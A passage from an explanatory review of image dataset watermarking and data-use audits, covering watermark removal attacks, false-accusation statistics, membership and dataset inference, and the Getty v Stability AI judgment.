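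Other detectors often fail when the type of poison changes. *RPP* (2026) reports that Spectral Signatures, an older method that looks for unusual directions in a model's features, caught 93.1% of BadNets poison but only 12.1% of Narcissus poison. ASSET caught 92.1% of Narcissus poison but only 52.9% of Sleeper Agent poison. Detectors may also fail without warning. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that a combination of two detectors had an AUROC of at least 0.996 on chest X-rays but only 0.545 in another setting, where the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time.

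SCR's results are much more consistent, but its tests did not include Narcissus. In the tests where poisoned images kept their correct labels, the attacker altered at least 10% of the target class. Narcissus can work with 0.5% of one class in CIFAR-10, so SCR would have far fewer examples for estimating a shared shift.

SCR also assumes that the attacker has targeted a single class. Without the comparison between classes, its false positive rate rose to between 47% and 63%. This limitation probably determines which dataset watermarks it would remove. Two of the triggers that Li, Liu and colleagues tested as watermarks, BadNets and Blended, were also among SCR's twelve attacks. On CIFAR-10, it caught 98.2% of the BadNets samples and 100% of the Blended samples, so it would probably remove an owner's targeted backdoor watermark. Radioactive data gives the images in a class a shared shift, but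 it might escape if the owner marks every class equally, because no class would stand out. Unlearnable examples that cover the whole dataset might escape for the same reason.

Seals are useful for protecting the required clean reference images. A developer who cannot verify millions of scraped pictures could still check 30 per class by hand, or only 300 in total for CIFAR-10, and store their hashes. The developer could then use the hashes to detect any later replacement.

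## What must an attacker not know or be able to do?

Most of the audits described so far involve developers who train in the usual way. A developer who expects an audit may try to remove the watermark first, so each method depends on limits to what the developer knows and can do.

In the nineteenth century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A published method cannot stay secret, but its user can draw a new key. *Watermarking security part I* applies Kerckhoffs's principle, a standard rule in cryptography, to watermarks. The owner chooses a technique and draws a private key at random, and the opponent knows the technique but not the key.

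SpectralCanary blends a secret picture, called the canary, into a whole collection. Ho and colleagues assume that an attacker has the published pictures and may know the algorithm and its settings, but the owner must hide the canary, the original pictures and the trained detector. Even perfect secrecy is not always enough, because some attacks work without any knowledge of the watermark.

### Attackers who know nothing about the watermark

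Wang, Sun and colleagues tested ordinary damage and deliberate removal in their benchmark of dataset watermarks. To test ordinary damage, they blurred celebrity portraits, added strong noise or compressed them heavily as JPEGs, then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the results. Detection accuracy for the Recipe watermark stayed at or above 89%. They also tried their own removal attack, which needs neither the key nor any information about the watermark. The table shows detection accuracy after LoRA fine-tuning, with the range over three versions of the attack.

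| Watermark | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 97% | 48–56% |
| DiffusionShield | 99% | 98–100% |
| DIAGNOSIS | 40% | 68–78% |
| SIREN | 55% | 52% |

According to the abstract, the attack removes dataset watermarks completely without affecting fine-tuning, but these results support complete removal only for Recipe. SIREN's accuracy was already near 50%, and the rise for DIAGNOSIS suggests that the measurements vary a lot between training runs. The drop for Recipe shows that its detector does not accept everything, but the results do not resolve the earlier doubt about DiffusionShield's detector.

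The evidence that the attack does no harm is also weak. The researchers measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated pictures with real ones and is lower when they are more alike. For Recipe, FID rose from 240 before the attack to between 258 and 270 after it, although the pictures matched their prompts slightly better. On SDXL, a newer model, the change in FID ranged from −45 to +80 points. The researchers calculated each FID score from only 250 generated pictures, so the results are probably too noisy to show whether the attack harms image quality.

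Diffusion purification also needs no key, and it is a clearer example because it hid Zhu and colleagues' watermark almost completely. SpectralCanary survived a similar test in which a diffusion model redrew every training picture, but Ho and colleagues tested only one strength. Stronger redrawing might remove more of the mark but lower image quality further.

A developer can also try to remove the watermark after training by copying the model. In *On the Effectiveness of Dataset Watermarking in Adversarial Settings*, Tekgul and Asokan (2022) trained classifiers on radioactive data, then trained new classifiers to imitate the originals' answers on 100,000 unrelated photographs. The black-box test, which checks whether a model makes smaller errors on marked pictures, still detected the watermark in eight of the ten copies. The two copies it missed had lost 5 and 7 percentage points of accuracy,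 but it detected another copy that had also lost 7 points.

The test on the weights also succeeded for eight of the ten copies, with one change to the method. Tekgul and Asokan used marked pictures to fit the map between the two networks' features. Those pictures contain the secret directions, so the p-values no longer have the guarantee they had in the original test. The modified test raised no false alarms on the few unmarked models they checked, which is encouraging but doesn't replace that guarantee.

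### Knowing the method but not the key

An attacker who knows the algorithm can build the detector but still has to find the key. Zhu and colleagues ran their detector with random keys on marked pictures containing four kinds of poison, and the AUROC was close to 0.5 each time. They also proved that marked and unmarked pictures have the same expected score when the key is random. They conclude that the watermark is hard to detect without the key.

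The evidence doesn't support such a broad conclusion. Reversing every sign in a key reverses the order in which the detector ranks pictures, so an AUROC of 0.6 becomes 0.4. A random key is as likely as its reverse, so the average AUROC over random keys is 0.5 for any watermark, including one whose key an attacker could easily work out. The experiment shows that guessing keys at random fails, but an attacker can study the marked pictures instead. For example, WMD, a detector that needs no key, found several other watermarks by comparing a suspect collection with an unmarked one.

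An attacker may not need the exact key either. Bas and Furon, in *Key Length Estimation of Zero-Bit Watermarking Schemes*, measure security by the chance of guessing any key that works as well as the original. The detector for the 48-bit watermark from the first section accepts 41 or more matching bits, so any string that close to the key will also flag an undamaged marked picture. A random guess succeeds about once in 3.2 million tries, which makes the key about as hard to guess as a 22-bit key. In this example, a looser threshold makes the watermark more robust but also easier to guess. However, Bas and Furon studied detectors that use a form of correlation and found that security and robustness need not conflict.

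Ho and colleagues tested attackers who knew SpectralCanary's algorithm, blending strength and frequency settings, but not the canary, the original pictures or the detector. They tried three attacks, one of which estimates the shared pattern from the marked collection. Mild versions left detection largely intact. Even the strongest attack had to raise FID by more than 25 points to reduce detection to the level of a model trained on unmarked pictures, and it changed the training pictures considerably.

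A loss of 25 points is large, but not far outside the range that some invisible watermarks produce on their own. In the same paper's comparison across five datasets, training on watermarked pictures changed FID by as much as 22 points in either direction, depending on the method and dataset. A developer who cares more about avoiding detection than about quality might accept that loss.

The three attacks also show only the minimum an informed attacker could do, because SpectralCanary's designers chose them. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested networks trained to remove the mark or better ways of estimating the shared pattern. An attacker who knows the algorithm can generate any number of training examples with other canaries, so a trained removal network is a realistic threat.

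### Many pictures with the same mark

A generator learns a watermark most easily when many training pictures share it, but this repetition also helps an attacker find the key. *Watermarking Attack*, by Cayre, Fontaine and Furon, studies owners who mark many items with one key. It measures security by how much marked material an attacker needs to estimate the key accurately, and how much computing the estimate takes. *Kerckhoffs-based embedding security classes for WOA data-hiding* reports that, for some designs, an attacker needs only marked files.

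A rough calculation shows how quickly a simple pattern can leak. Suppose a mark moves each pixel value up or down by 8/255, or about 0.031, in the same direction in every picture. If the value at one position normally varies between pictures with a standard deviation of 0.25, the mark is lost in that variation. But the average over N independent pictures has a standard deviation of only

$$\frac{0.25}{\sqrt N}$$

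For 10,000 pictures the standard deviation is 0.0025, so the shift is more than 12 standard deviations. An attacker who knew the average without the mark could read the key's signs almost perfectly.

An attacker may need far fewer pictures to approximate the key. Suppose the detector's threshold is half of what the mark adds to the score, as in one version of Zhu and colleagues' guarantee. A key with three quarters of its signs right would still flag about half of the marked pictures, and under the assumptions above, 30 pictures would be enough to estimate it.

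Using a single key for 50,000 pictures therefore looks risky. The attacker would have to know the average of the unmarked pictures to well within 0.03, which is plausible for a standard collection like CIFAR-10 but harder for a photographer's own work. A separate key for each picture would prevent this kind of averaging but would be impractical for a large collection.

SpectralCanary's canary may be harder to estimate because it is an ordinary picture. The average of a marked collection contains 2% of the canary's broad shapes and colours, mixed with whatever the pictures already have in common, such as a plain background. An attacker who removes everything the pictures share will also remove some of their real content, which could explain part of the loss of quality in the tests.

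*Kerckhoffs-based embedding security classes* also presents designs that make the key hard to estimate from marked files, and ranks them by how much those files reveal. In the strongest class, marked files have the same statistical distribution as unmarked ones, so an attacker learns nothing about the key from any number of marked files.

Such a watermark would be useless for most of the audits described here. If the marked pictures have the same distribution whatever the key is, a generator trained on them can't learn anything about the key unless it memorises individual pictures. Radioactivity depends on a regularity in the training data, and an attacker with enough of the same data can look for it. Owners can make the regularity hard to find or remove, but they can't eliminate it. Tests in which the owner publishes one of two random versions of each picture avoid this problem because they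 detect memorisation of individual pictures, not a shared pattern.

In 2020, Sablayrolles and colleagues expected that a developer could find the secret directions used in their radioactive data. They described the method as a proof of concept that resists only "blind attacks", such as a change of architecture or training procedure, and hoped that later work would meet Kerckhoffs's standard. Two years later, Tekgul and Asokan left tests of deliberate removal to future work.

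### Original pictures and answers from the detector

An attacker can learn more about the canary from a single original than from thousands of marked pictures. With SpectralCanary, the difference between an original and its marked copy depends only on that picture, the canary and the settings. An attacker who knows the settings can therefore use one pair to work out most of what the canary contributes, apart from rounding errors. This would weaken the protection of the whole collection, because the owner uses the same canary throughout.

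Photographers may find it hard to keep every original private. A customer may have licensed an unmarked file years ago, or an old website may still hold a copy. An owner who uses a shared key should therefore leave out pictures that have already circulated without a mark.

Access to the detector is another risk, even if the attacker sees only a yes or a no. An attacker can change a picture slightly, see whether the answer changes, and gradually locate the boundary between the two answers. *Watermarking security part I* roughly estimates the number of tries needed. For a simple design that spreads a signal across the picture, it is about the length of the signal. For known asymmetric designs, which use different keys to mark and detect, it is about the square of that length. If the signal covers the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, the estimates are about 3,000 and 9 million tries.

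Strangers can query a public service such as Google's SynthID detector, but the owner of a photo collection can keep a detector offline and run it only on pictures from suspect models. Zhu and colleagues' scheme is more exposed because every permitted user receives the key and the detection software. Ho and colleagues have not tested SpectralCanary against an attacker who can query its detector.

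In a black-box audit, the developer also controls the model that answers the auditor's queries. Tekgul and Asokan note that a developer who has the whole marked dataset could check each query against it and return a random answer to any match. This would defeat the black-box test for radioactive data, which submits the published marked pictures. The test needed about 100 queries, half of them marked, when 10% of CIFAR-10 carried marks, and fewer than 20 when 20% did. A short test is harder to notice, but a developer who checks every query would still catch it. The auditor could add noise to the pictures to avoid an exact match, but Tekgul and Asokan did not test this.

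Other audits have a similar problem. In the SpectralCanary experiments, Ho and colleagues used the collection's own captions as prompts. A hostile service could recognise these, though an auditor could reword them. Data Taggants never publishes its keys, so a service would not find them by matching queries against the training set. However, the keys are images of random noise, and a service could refuse such inputs.

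### When the key leaks

SpectralCanary's protection depends almost entirely on keeping the canary secret, because an attacker who has both the canary and the settings can reverse the blend. Ho and colleagues show that the reversal is exact except for the clipping and rounding of pixel values when the image is saved. At the normal blending strength of 0.02, reversing the blend increases the overall rounding error by only about 2%, so apart from any clipped pixels, the attacker recovers an image practically identical to the original.

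An attacker who knows only part of the key can defeat detection. Zhu and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew which pixel values carried their watermark and blanked them out. Detection AUROC fell to 0.50, which is chance level, for both kinds of unlearnable images, whether the owner had added the watermark after poisoning or during it.

Blanking did heavy damage in this test because the mark covered 2,000 of the 3,072 values in each picture. It would do much less damage to larger pictures. For pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, the theory allows a single-key mark on as little as 2.3% of the values. Such small coverage makes the mark efficient, but it would also let an attacker who knows the positions remove the mark with little damage to the picture.

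The number of people with the key also matters. An auditor can keep a canary secret, but a key that permitted users need to detect poison has to reach all of them, and one careless or dishonest user can expose it. Zhu and colleagues suggest changing keys every month. But a new key protects only newly marked files, because anyone who has an older version and its key can keep both. Each new release of the same pictures also gives attackers another version to compare, a threat that Ho and colleagues say they have not tested. A separate authentication key prevents forgery but doesn't stop attackers from removing the watermark.

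### Does it matter if removal also destroys the poison?

Zhu and colleagues argue that successful attacks on their watermark don't matter because those attacks also neutralise the poison. The table shows their results for two kinds of unlearnable images, UE and AP. A model trained on clean images has an accuracy of about 95%. The first three rows use watermarks on 1,500 values, and the last two use 2,000.

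| Change to the pictures | AUROC for the watermark | Accuracy of a model trained on them |
|---|---|---|
| Very strong Gaussian noise | 0.79–0.80 | 14–16% |
| Very strong Laplacian noise | 0.58–0.62 | 11–13% |
| Diffusion purification | 0.52–0.53 | 85% |
| Noise designed to defeat the watermark | 0.56–0.62 | 68–76% |
| Blanking the marked values | 0.50 | 55–61% |

Very strong noise makes the pictures useless to everyone, which unintentionally protects the owner. Purification is much more useful to an attacker. It requires less knowledge than blanking the marked values, hides the watermark almost as well, and leaves far better training data.

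The argument is reasonable if the watermark is only a warning label, because a picture without working poison doesn't need one. It also holds in a narrow sense for an owner who only wanted to make the pictures unusable, because purification has already defeated that protection and a surviving watermark would not restore it.

The argument fails for a data-use audit, because a developer who purifies the pictures can train on them without permission and leave the detector almost nothing to find. The results for the two backdoors suggest that purification may barely reduce the model's accuracy. Their pictures were good training data apart from the backdoor, and models trained on the purified versions still had an accuracy of 93%, compared with 93% to 95% before purification. Purification could have a similar effect on clean pictures that an owner marks for an audit with this kind of watermark,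 and those pictures would contain no poison to make them less useful to the developer.

### What each audit assumes

The table lists the main assumptions and the evidence for each. Someone who has the key may also be able to forge a claim of ownership, which is a separate problem from removing the watermark.

| The attacker must not... | Audits and checks affected | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| know the key | All methods with a secret mark | Ho and colleagues show that the canary's blend is reversible up to rounding. Knowing the marked positions brought Zhu and colleagues' detector to 0.50. |
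| rebuild the pictures before training | File scans, poison labels, and generator audits with Recipe or SIREN | Purification brought poison labels to about 0.52. Recipe fell from 97% to 48–56% in tests by Wang, Sun and colleagues. SpectralCanary largely survived one such test. |
| estimate the mark from many pictures | Radioactive data, SpectralCanary, and poison labels with one key | Sablayrolles and colleagues expect this to work on radioactive data. Three attacks on SpectralCanary caused substantial damage. Poison labels remain untested. |
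| obtain original pictures | SpectralCanary and radioactive data | The designs assume private originals, but no experiment has measured the effect of a leak. |
| query the detector freely | Methods with a public or widely shared detector | Theory suggests that a few thousand tries may defeat a simple design. SpectralCanary remains untested. |
| recognise the auditor's queries | Black-box tests that reuse published pictures or captions | Tekgul and Asokan describe the problem but did not test it. |
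| rewrite the captions | DIAGNOSIS and EnTruth with trigger words | DIAGNOSIS fell from 99.9% to 0.4% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 in tests by Ho and colleagues. |
| replace both a file and its published hash | Hash checks for poisoned files | This follows from the design. A digital signature would prevent it. |

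## What does a positive result prove?

A positive audit shows that a model responded to the owner's key more strongly than expected of a model trained without the owner's watermarked images. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares this kind of test to a trial. The null hypothesis acts as a legal presumption, and whoever wants to overturn it carries the burden of proof. The threshold sets how often the test wrongly flags a model that wasn't trained on the watermarked images.

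A random key makes that burden much easier to meet. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, give a simple rule. Suppose an owner draws one of N equally likely keys before publishing and later scores the suspect model against all N. The owner makes an accusation only if the true key is among the k highest scores. If the draw had no influence on the model, then

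$$P(\text{false accusation})\le \frac{k}{N}$$

For any model, only k of the N keys can rank in the top k, so a key drawn at random ranks there with probability k/N. With 1,000 keys and a cut-off at the top ten, the false positive rate is at most 1%. The owner needs no reference model because the unused keys provide the comparison. Data Taggants and the test on radioactive weights rely on the same argument.

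### How an innocent model can test positive

Many audits use a reference model instead of unused keys, and a badly chosen one can make an innocent developer look guilty. Ho and colleagues describe a SpectralCanary result as "calibrated statistical evidence, not cryptographic attribution". Generating more pictures doesn't correct a bad choice of reference model, and it makes the false result look stronger. Suppose an innocent model's pictures have slightly warmer colours than the reference model's, and the share scoring above some threshold differs by 20 percentage points. With 30 suspect pictures and 300 reference pictures, the p-value is about 0.11, so the owner makes no accusation. With 300 suspect pictures and the same difference, the p-value is about 6 in a million.

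The remedy is to test many innocent models that differ in design and training data. But even finding no false positives gives limited assurance. DIAGNOSIS flagged none of 180 models fine-tuned on unmarked pictures, which supports a false positive rate below about 1.7% with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 1% would take about 300 such models with none flagged, and the result would apply to the suspect model only if it resembled the models tested.

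The owner must also treat innocent and suspect models exactly the same way. Chen and Pattabiraman (2025), in *Anonymity Unveiled*, re-examined an audit by Wenger and colleagues that had reported no false positives. That audit used one procedure for marks the model had trained on and another for marks it had not. Chen and Pattabiraman found the real false positive rate was above 30%.

Repeated testing also leads to false accusations. An owner who tests 100 innocent models at a 1% false positive rate has a 63% chance of flagging at least one. Trying several keys, detectors or sets of prompts on one model similarly raises the risk of a false positive. The owner can compensate by dividing the permitted overall error rate by the number of tests. For a combined limit of 1% across 100 tests, the threshold for each test is 0.01%. This works only if the owner reports every test, including those that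 found nothing.

Some marks also resemble things that occur naturally. The X-ray watermark in X-Mark changed the predictions of a classifier that had not trained on marked images, and a canary's tint could match an artist's usual palette. The unused keys help here too, because they show how the suspect model responds to similar marks that nobody planted. If an owner draws one of 128 patterns at random and it ranks first, the chance of a false accusation is at most 0.8%. Stronger evidence requires more patterns, which are easy to add when the key is a bit string but take much more work when each key needs its own trained detector.

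A match proves nothing if the claimant chose the key after the model's release. A dishonest claimant could submit ten noise pictures to any ImageNet classifier, record its top prediction for each, and present the pairs as Data Taggants keys. All ten would match, and the formula for random labels would give a p-value of 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>. That p-value would be invalid because the formula assumes that the claimant chose the labels before seeing the predictions.

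Finally, the model may have picked up the mark second-hand. SERUM and BitMark can pass from one generator's pictures into another model, so a developer who trained only on a competitor's output could test positive for a mark the competitor had picked up. The random-key rule does not rule this out, because the model did learn from pictures marked with the key. To distinguish the two cases, an auditor can look for traces of individual original pictures, which a model trained only on the competitor's output is less likely to have. Training records would give a clearer answer, and could also show whether the developer had a licence, which no watermark detector can measure.

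### From the false positive rate to the chance of guilt

Suppose a photographer audits 1,000 fine-tuned models from a public website, and the developers of ten of them used the marked pictures. The audit catches 90% of the guilty developers and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones. It should flag nine guilty developers and about ten of the 990 innocent ones, so the chance that a flagged developer used the pictures is about 48%.

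In general, let π be the share of suspects who used the pictures, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate. Then

$$P(\text{used}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{\pi T}{\pi T+(1-\pi)F}$$

The table shows how this chance changes when T stays at 90%.

| Chance of use before the audit | F = 5% | F = 1% | F = 0.1% | F = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 48% | 90% | 99% |
| 10% | 67% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
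| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |

Other evidence can raise the starting chance. If server logs show that a developer's crawler downloaded the collection, 50% may be a reasonable estimate, and a positive result from the same audit then raises it to 99%. An owner who tests models without a reason for suspicion needs a much lower false positive rate to reach the same confidence.

A second audit can also help, but only if its errors are independent of the first audit's. Another batch of pictures from the same model, tested with the same key, would repeat any coincidence of colour or style. A separate collection with its own random key would be better, and a second positive result from it would raise the chance in the photographer's example from 48% to about 99%.

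F has to cover every way of accusing an innocent developer, including mistakes outside the statistical test. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the owner mixed up the files or chose an unsuitable reference model, and that mistake would produce a positive result, F is at least 0.1%, even if the p-value is 10<sup>−53</sup>.

### Counterfeit marks and dated keys

Backdoor verification, which checks whether a secret trigger changes a classifier's answers, can also be undermined by forgery. In *Forging the Unforgeable*, Li, Liu and colleagues showed that a developer can forge a trigger after being accused. The forged trigger looks different from the owner's but has much the same effect on the suspect model. Neither trigger produces the planted behaviour in a model trained on clean pictures.

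In tests of six backdoor watermarks on two image collections and two kinds of network, the counterfeits were at least as statistically significant as the originals. A false claimant could therefore present evidence that looks as good as the real owner's and dispute who planted the behaviour.

This is possible because the test measures only the model's behaviour, and different triggers can cause the same behaviour. Li, Liu and colleagues also prove that the test cannot distinguish two triggers that have the same effect on every picture. That is nearly true by definition. The experiments are more important evidence because they show that a developer can find a suitable counterfeit in practice.

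A counterfeit trigger has limited value as a defence, though. It doesn't explain why the model also reacts to the owner's trigger, and the developer needed the marked dataset to make the counterfeit. It creates doubt mainly when neither side can prove which trigger came first, so Li, Liu and colleagues recommend a cryptographic timestamp or a link between the watermark and an outside record that others can check.

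An owner can do this without revealing the key. Let K be the key, D a hash of the marked files, A the plan for the audit and r a long random number. Before releasing the pictures, the owner computes

$$c=\mathrm{SHA256}(r,K,D,A)$$

and registers c with a service that records the date. In a dispute, the owner gives the four inputs to a neutral expert, who recomputes c. The owner cannot feasibly find a different key that gives the same value, and r stops anyone from guessing a short key by trying every possibility. An HMAC tag alone would not be enough, because anyone with its secret key could compute it at any time.

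The plan should specify the detector, the threshold, the prompts and the number of pictures. Otherwise the owner could fix the key in advance and still adjust the test until it gave a positive result.

A date also doesn't prove that the owner chose the key fairly. Someone could register 1,000 keys separately and later reveal only the one that worked best. At a 1% false positive rate, about ten would give a positive result on an innocent model. One remedy is to register all the keys for a collection in a single list. Another is to register a secret number, then combine it with the result of a later public lottery to produce the key, so that the owner can't pick a convenient one.

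A timestamp, such as a blockchain registration, should cost little compared with a lawsuit, because a single 256-bit value can cover a whole collection. But Li, Liu and colleagues say that owners rarely use timestamps, because of the cost and complexity.

### Audits that need no watermark

Many pictures are already online without a watermark, so their owners need another kind of test. Models tend to make smaller errors on examples they trained on, and membership inference uses this to test whether a model trained on a particular picture.

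Most membership inference tests for diffusion models measure how well the network predicts noise, which an ordinary image service doesn't reveal. *Towards Black-Box Membership Inference Attack for Diffusion Models* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that needs only a service that makes variations of a submitted picture.

Even with good access, the ordinary test for whether a picture was used in training gives a weak signal. Chen and Pattabiraman tried a leading method on a classifier for small photographs. It used 128 shadow models, which an auditor trains to imitate the suspect model, and found 27.21% of the training pictures at a false positive rate of 0.1%. They then let users add small, unusual changes to their own pictures, which made up 0.005% to 0.1% of the training set. Across their experiments, the audit detected an average of 100% of the users' marked sets with no false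 positives. The comparison somewhat favours marking, because the audit of marked pictures pools several from each user while the ordinary test judges one at a time.

The false positive rates for ordinary membership inference also come from laboratory experiments. Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody outside a company can find the rate for a large commercial model, because that would mean training the model again without the disputed picture. Auditors usually estimate the rate by testing other pictures they know the developer didn't use. Suppose half of all models trained without the disputed picture would, by chance, make no error on it, while all of them would make a large error on the comparison pictures. The auditor would estimate a false positive rate of zero when the true rate was 50%.

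Choosing better comparison pictures doesn't fully solve the problem. Newer photographs may show different subjects, and publishing a picture can change what a model learns from other sources. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked the name Harry Potter at random from a list. A language model that wasn't trained on the books would still assign that name a higher probability than the unused ones, because other people write about Harry Potter. A random mark that nobody notices largely avoids this problem, since people are unlikely to discuss or imitate it.

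*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that membership inference tests also often misclassify images that closely resemble a training image as training images. An accused developer could demonstrate such errors in court to discredit the auditor.

Dataset inference combines weak signals from many pictures. The main example for diffusion models is *CDI* (Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues, 2025). As *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (2025) explains, the owner supplies the suspect pictures and a second set from the same source that the developer certainly didn't use. Software takes several membership measurements from each picture, and a simple statistical model, fitted on separate parts of both sets, combines them into one score. Welch's t-test then checks whether the suspect pictures have a higher average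 score than the second set, at the 1% significance level. CDI repeats this with different random splits and averages the p-values.

Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues report more than 99% confidence with as few as 70 pictures. That confidence depends on the owner's published and unpublished pictures being alike. If the owner published the best photographs and kept the rejects, the test could be positive even if the model never trained on the published ones. Averaging several p-values can also understate the risk of error, and doubling the average is a safe correction.

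The number of images needed varies between models. *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) added measurements based on a model's repeated regeneration of its own output and compared 86 combinations of test and model. The added measurements reduced the number of images needed for a p-value of 0.01 in 61 combinations, in several cases from 300–500 to under 150. Even with fewer images, the test still needs a matching comparison set. *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (2022) found that an earlier version of dataset inference, for classifiers, could lead to false accusations against developers who had trained on different data from the same distribution.

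Dataset usage inference estimates how much of a collection a developer used. Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, designed a version called NU-DUI for owners who have no comparison set. A generator of a different type from the suspect model redraws each picture, and the redrawn versions stand in for pictures outside the training set. The software also passes the originals through the generator's autoencoder, so that both groups have similar artefacts. It then treats the originals' scores as a mixture:

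$$p_U(s)=\pi\,p_M(s)+(1-\pi)\,p_N(s)$$

p<sub>M</sub> and p<sub>N</sub> describe the scores of pictures inside and outside the training set, and π is the share that the developer used. The process took 42.5 minutes on one graphics processor for 1,000 pictures and a model with 1.5 billion parameters. An earlier method would have needed more than 1,500 hours to train a single shadow model.

On that model, the best version of NU-DUI had an average error of 5.8 percentage points. On the one diffusion model tested, the average error was between 22 and 28 points. Across five models and four ways of estimating the share, the autoencoder step increased the average error in 15 cases, reduced it in four and left it unchanged in one. These results don't support Łapacz and colleagues' claim that the step accounts for much of the method's accuracy.

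A bigger problem for accusations is that the researchers didn't test NU-DUI on collections that the developer hadn't used at all. They reason that dataset inference already covers that case, but dataset inference needs the comparison set that NU-DUI was meant to replace. Without such a test, an estimate of 10% could come from a model trained on none of the images. NU-DUI is therefore more useful for measuring how much of a collection was used, once other evidence has established that some of it was.

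| Audit | Access to the model | What the owner needs | Control of false accusations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted random key | Often only its outputs | A mark added before release | Calculated from the random draw |
| Membership inference | Usually its errors or internal calculations | Shadow models or pictures known to be unused | Estimated, with no reliable bound for a commercial model |
| CDI | Membership measurements from a diffusion model | A matching set of unused pictures | A 1% test that fails if the sets differ |
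| NU-DUI | Membership measurements | A suitable generator of another type | Not measured for unused collections |

A planted mark is the better evidence if it survives training and the owner drew the key at random and registered it before release. For pictures already in circulation, dataset inference is more practical, but a positive result is better treated as a reason to demand training records than as proof. Zhang and colleagues also accept a third kind of evidence, which is a substantial part of the training data recovered from the model.

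### Visible marks in court

The evidence in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), an English High Court case about the image generator Stable Diffusion, included generated pictures with distorted copies of Getty's watermarks. These watermarks are grey banners with the name of Getty or its iStock library, which Getty places over the photographs it displays online. The marks were visible, so nobody needed a key or a detector to find them.

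Experts for both sides agreed that the banners appeared because the developers had trained the model on pictures containing them. They also thought that the training set had probably included many different pictures with the same banner, since a model trained repeatedly on one marked picture would tend to reproduce the whole picture. Stability AI admitted that at least some of the training images came from Getty's websites.

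The watermarks in the outputs did not show how many of Getty's works were used in training, and Mrs Justice Joanna Smith declined to make a finding on the number. Getty had no evidence linking the number of watermarked training images to the number of watermarked outputs, and nobody knew how many watermarked images Stability's filters had removed.

By then, Getty had dropped its claim over training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. For its trade mark claim, it had to show that each version of the model had produced a watermarked picture for at least one user in the country.

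Getty's team had searched for prompts that produced the banners, often using captions from its own website. Stability's expert called the results "a proof of existence", and both experts agreed that the results did not show how often ordinary users would see a banner. The judge relied partly on examples that users had posted online. She found that versions 1.2 to 1.4 had produced both kinds of banner for British users and that the version 2 models had produced Getty's. In the main experiments, 2,600 attempts with two later versions, SD XL and 1.6, produced no banners. Other experiments with these versions produced four, but the judge did not accept them as evidence of ordinary use.

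Getty won a trade mark ruling that the judge described as "both historic and extremely limited in scope". Its remaining copyright claim failed because she held that a model is not an infringing copy if it doesn't store copies of the photographs. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on that point, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images v Stability AI focus on trade mark infringement*. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the case was due before the Court of Appeal in 2026.

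The judgment also contains an example of how marked pictures can reach a developer indirectly. When a Getty banner appeared during the development of SD XL, a message in Stability's internal chat suggested that it came from people copying Getty's pictures to Pinterest. An invisible mark could reach a developer the same way, so finding one would not show which website the developer had copied.

Getty's team could keep trying prompts because a readable Getty banner is very unlikely to appear by chance. The same search would be misleading with an invisible mark. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would flag about 26 of 2,600 pictures from a model that was never trained on the owner's images, and an owner who showed a court only those 26 would seem to have a strong case.
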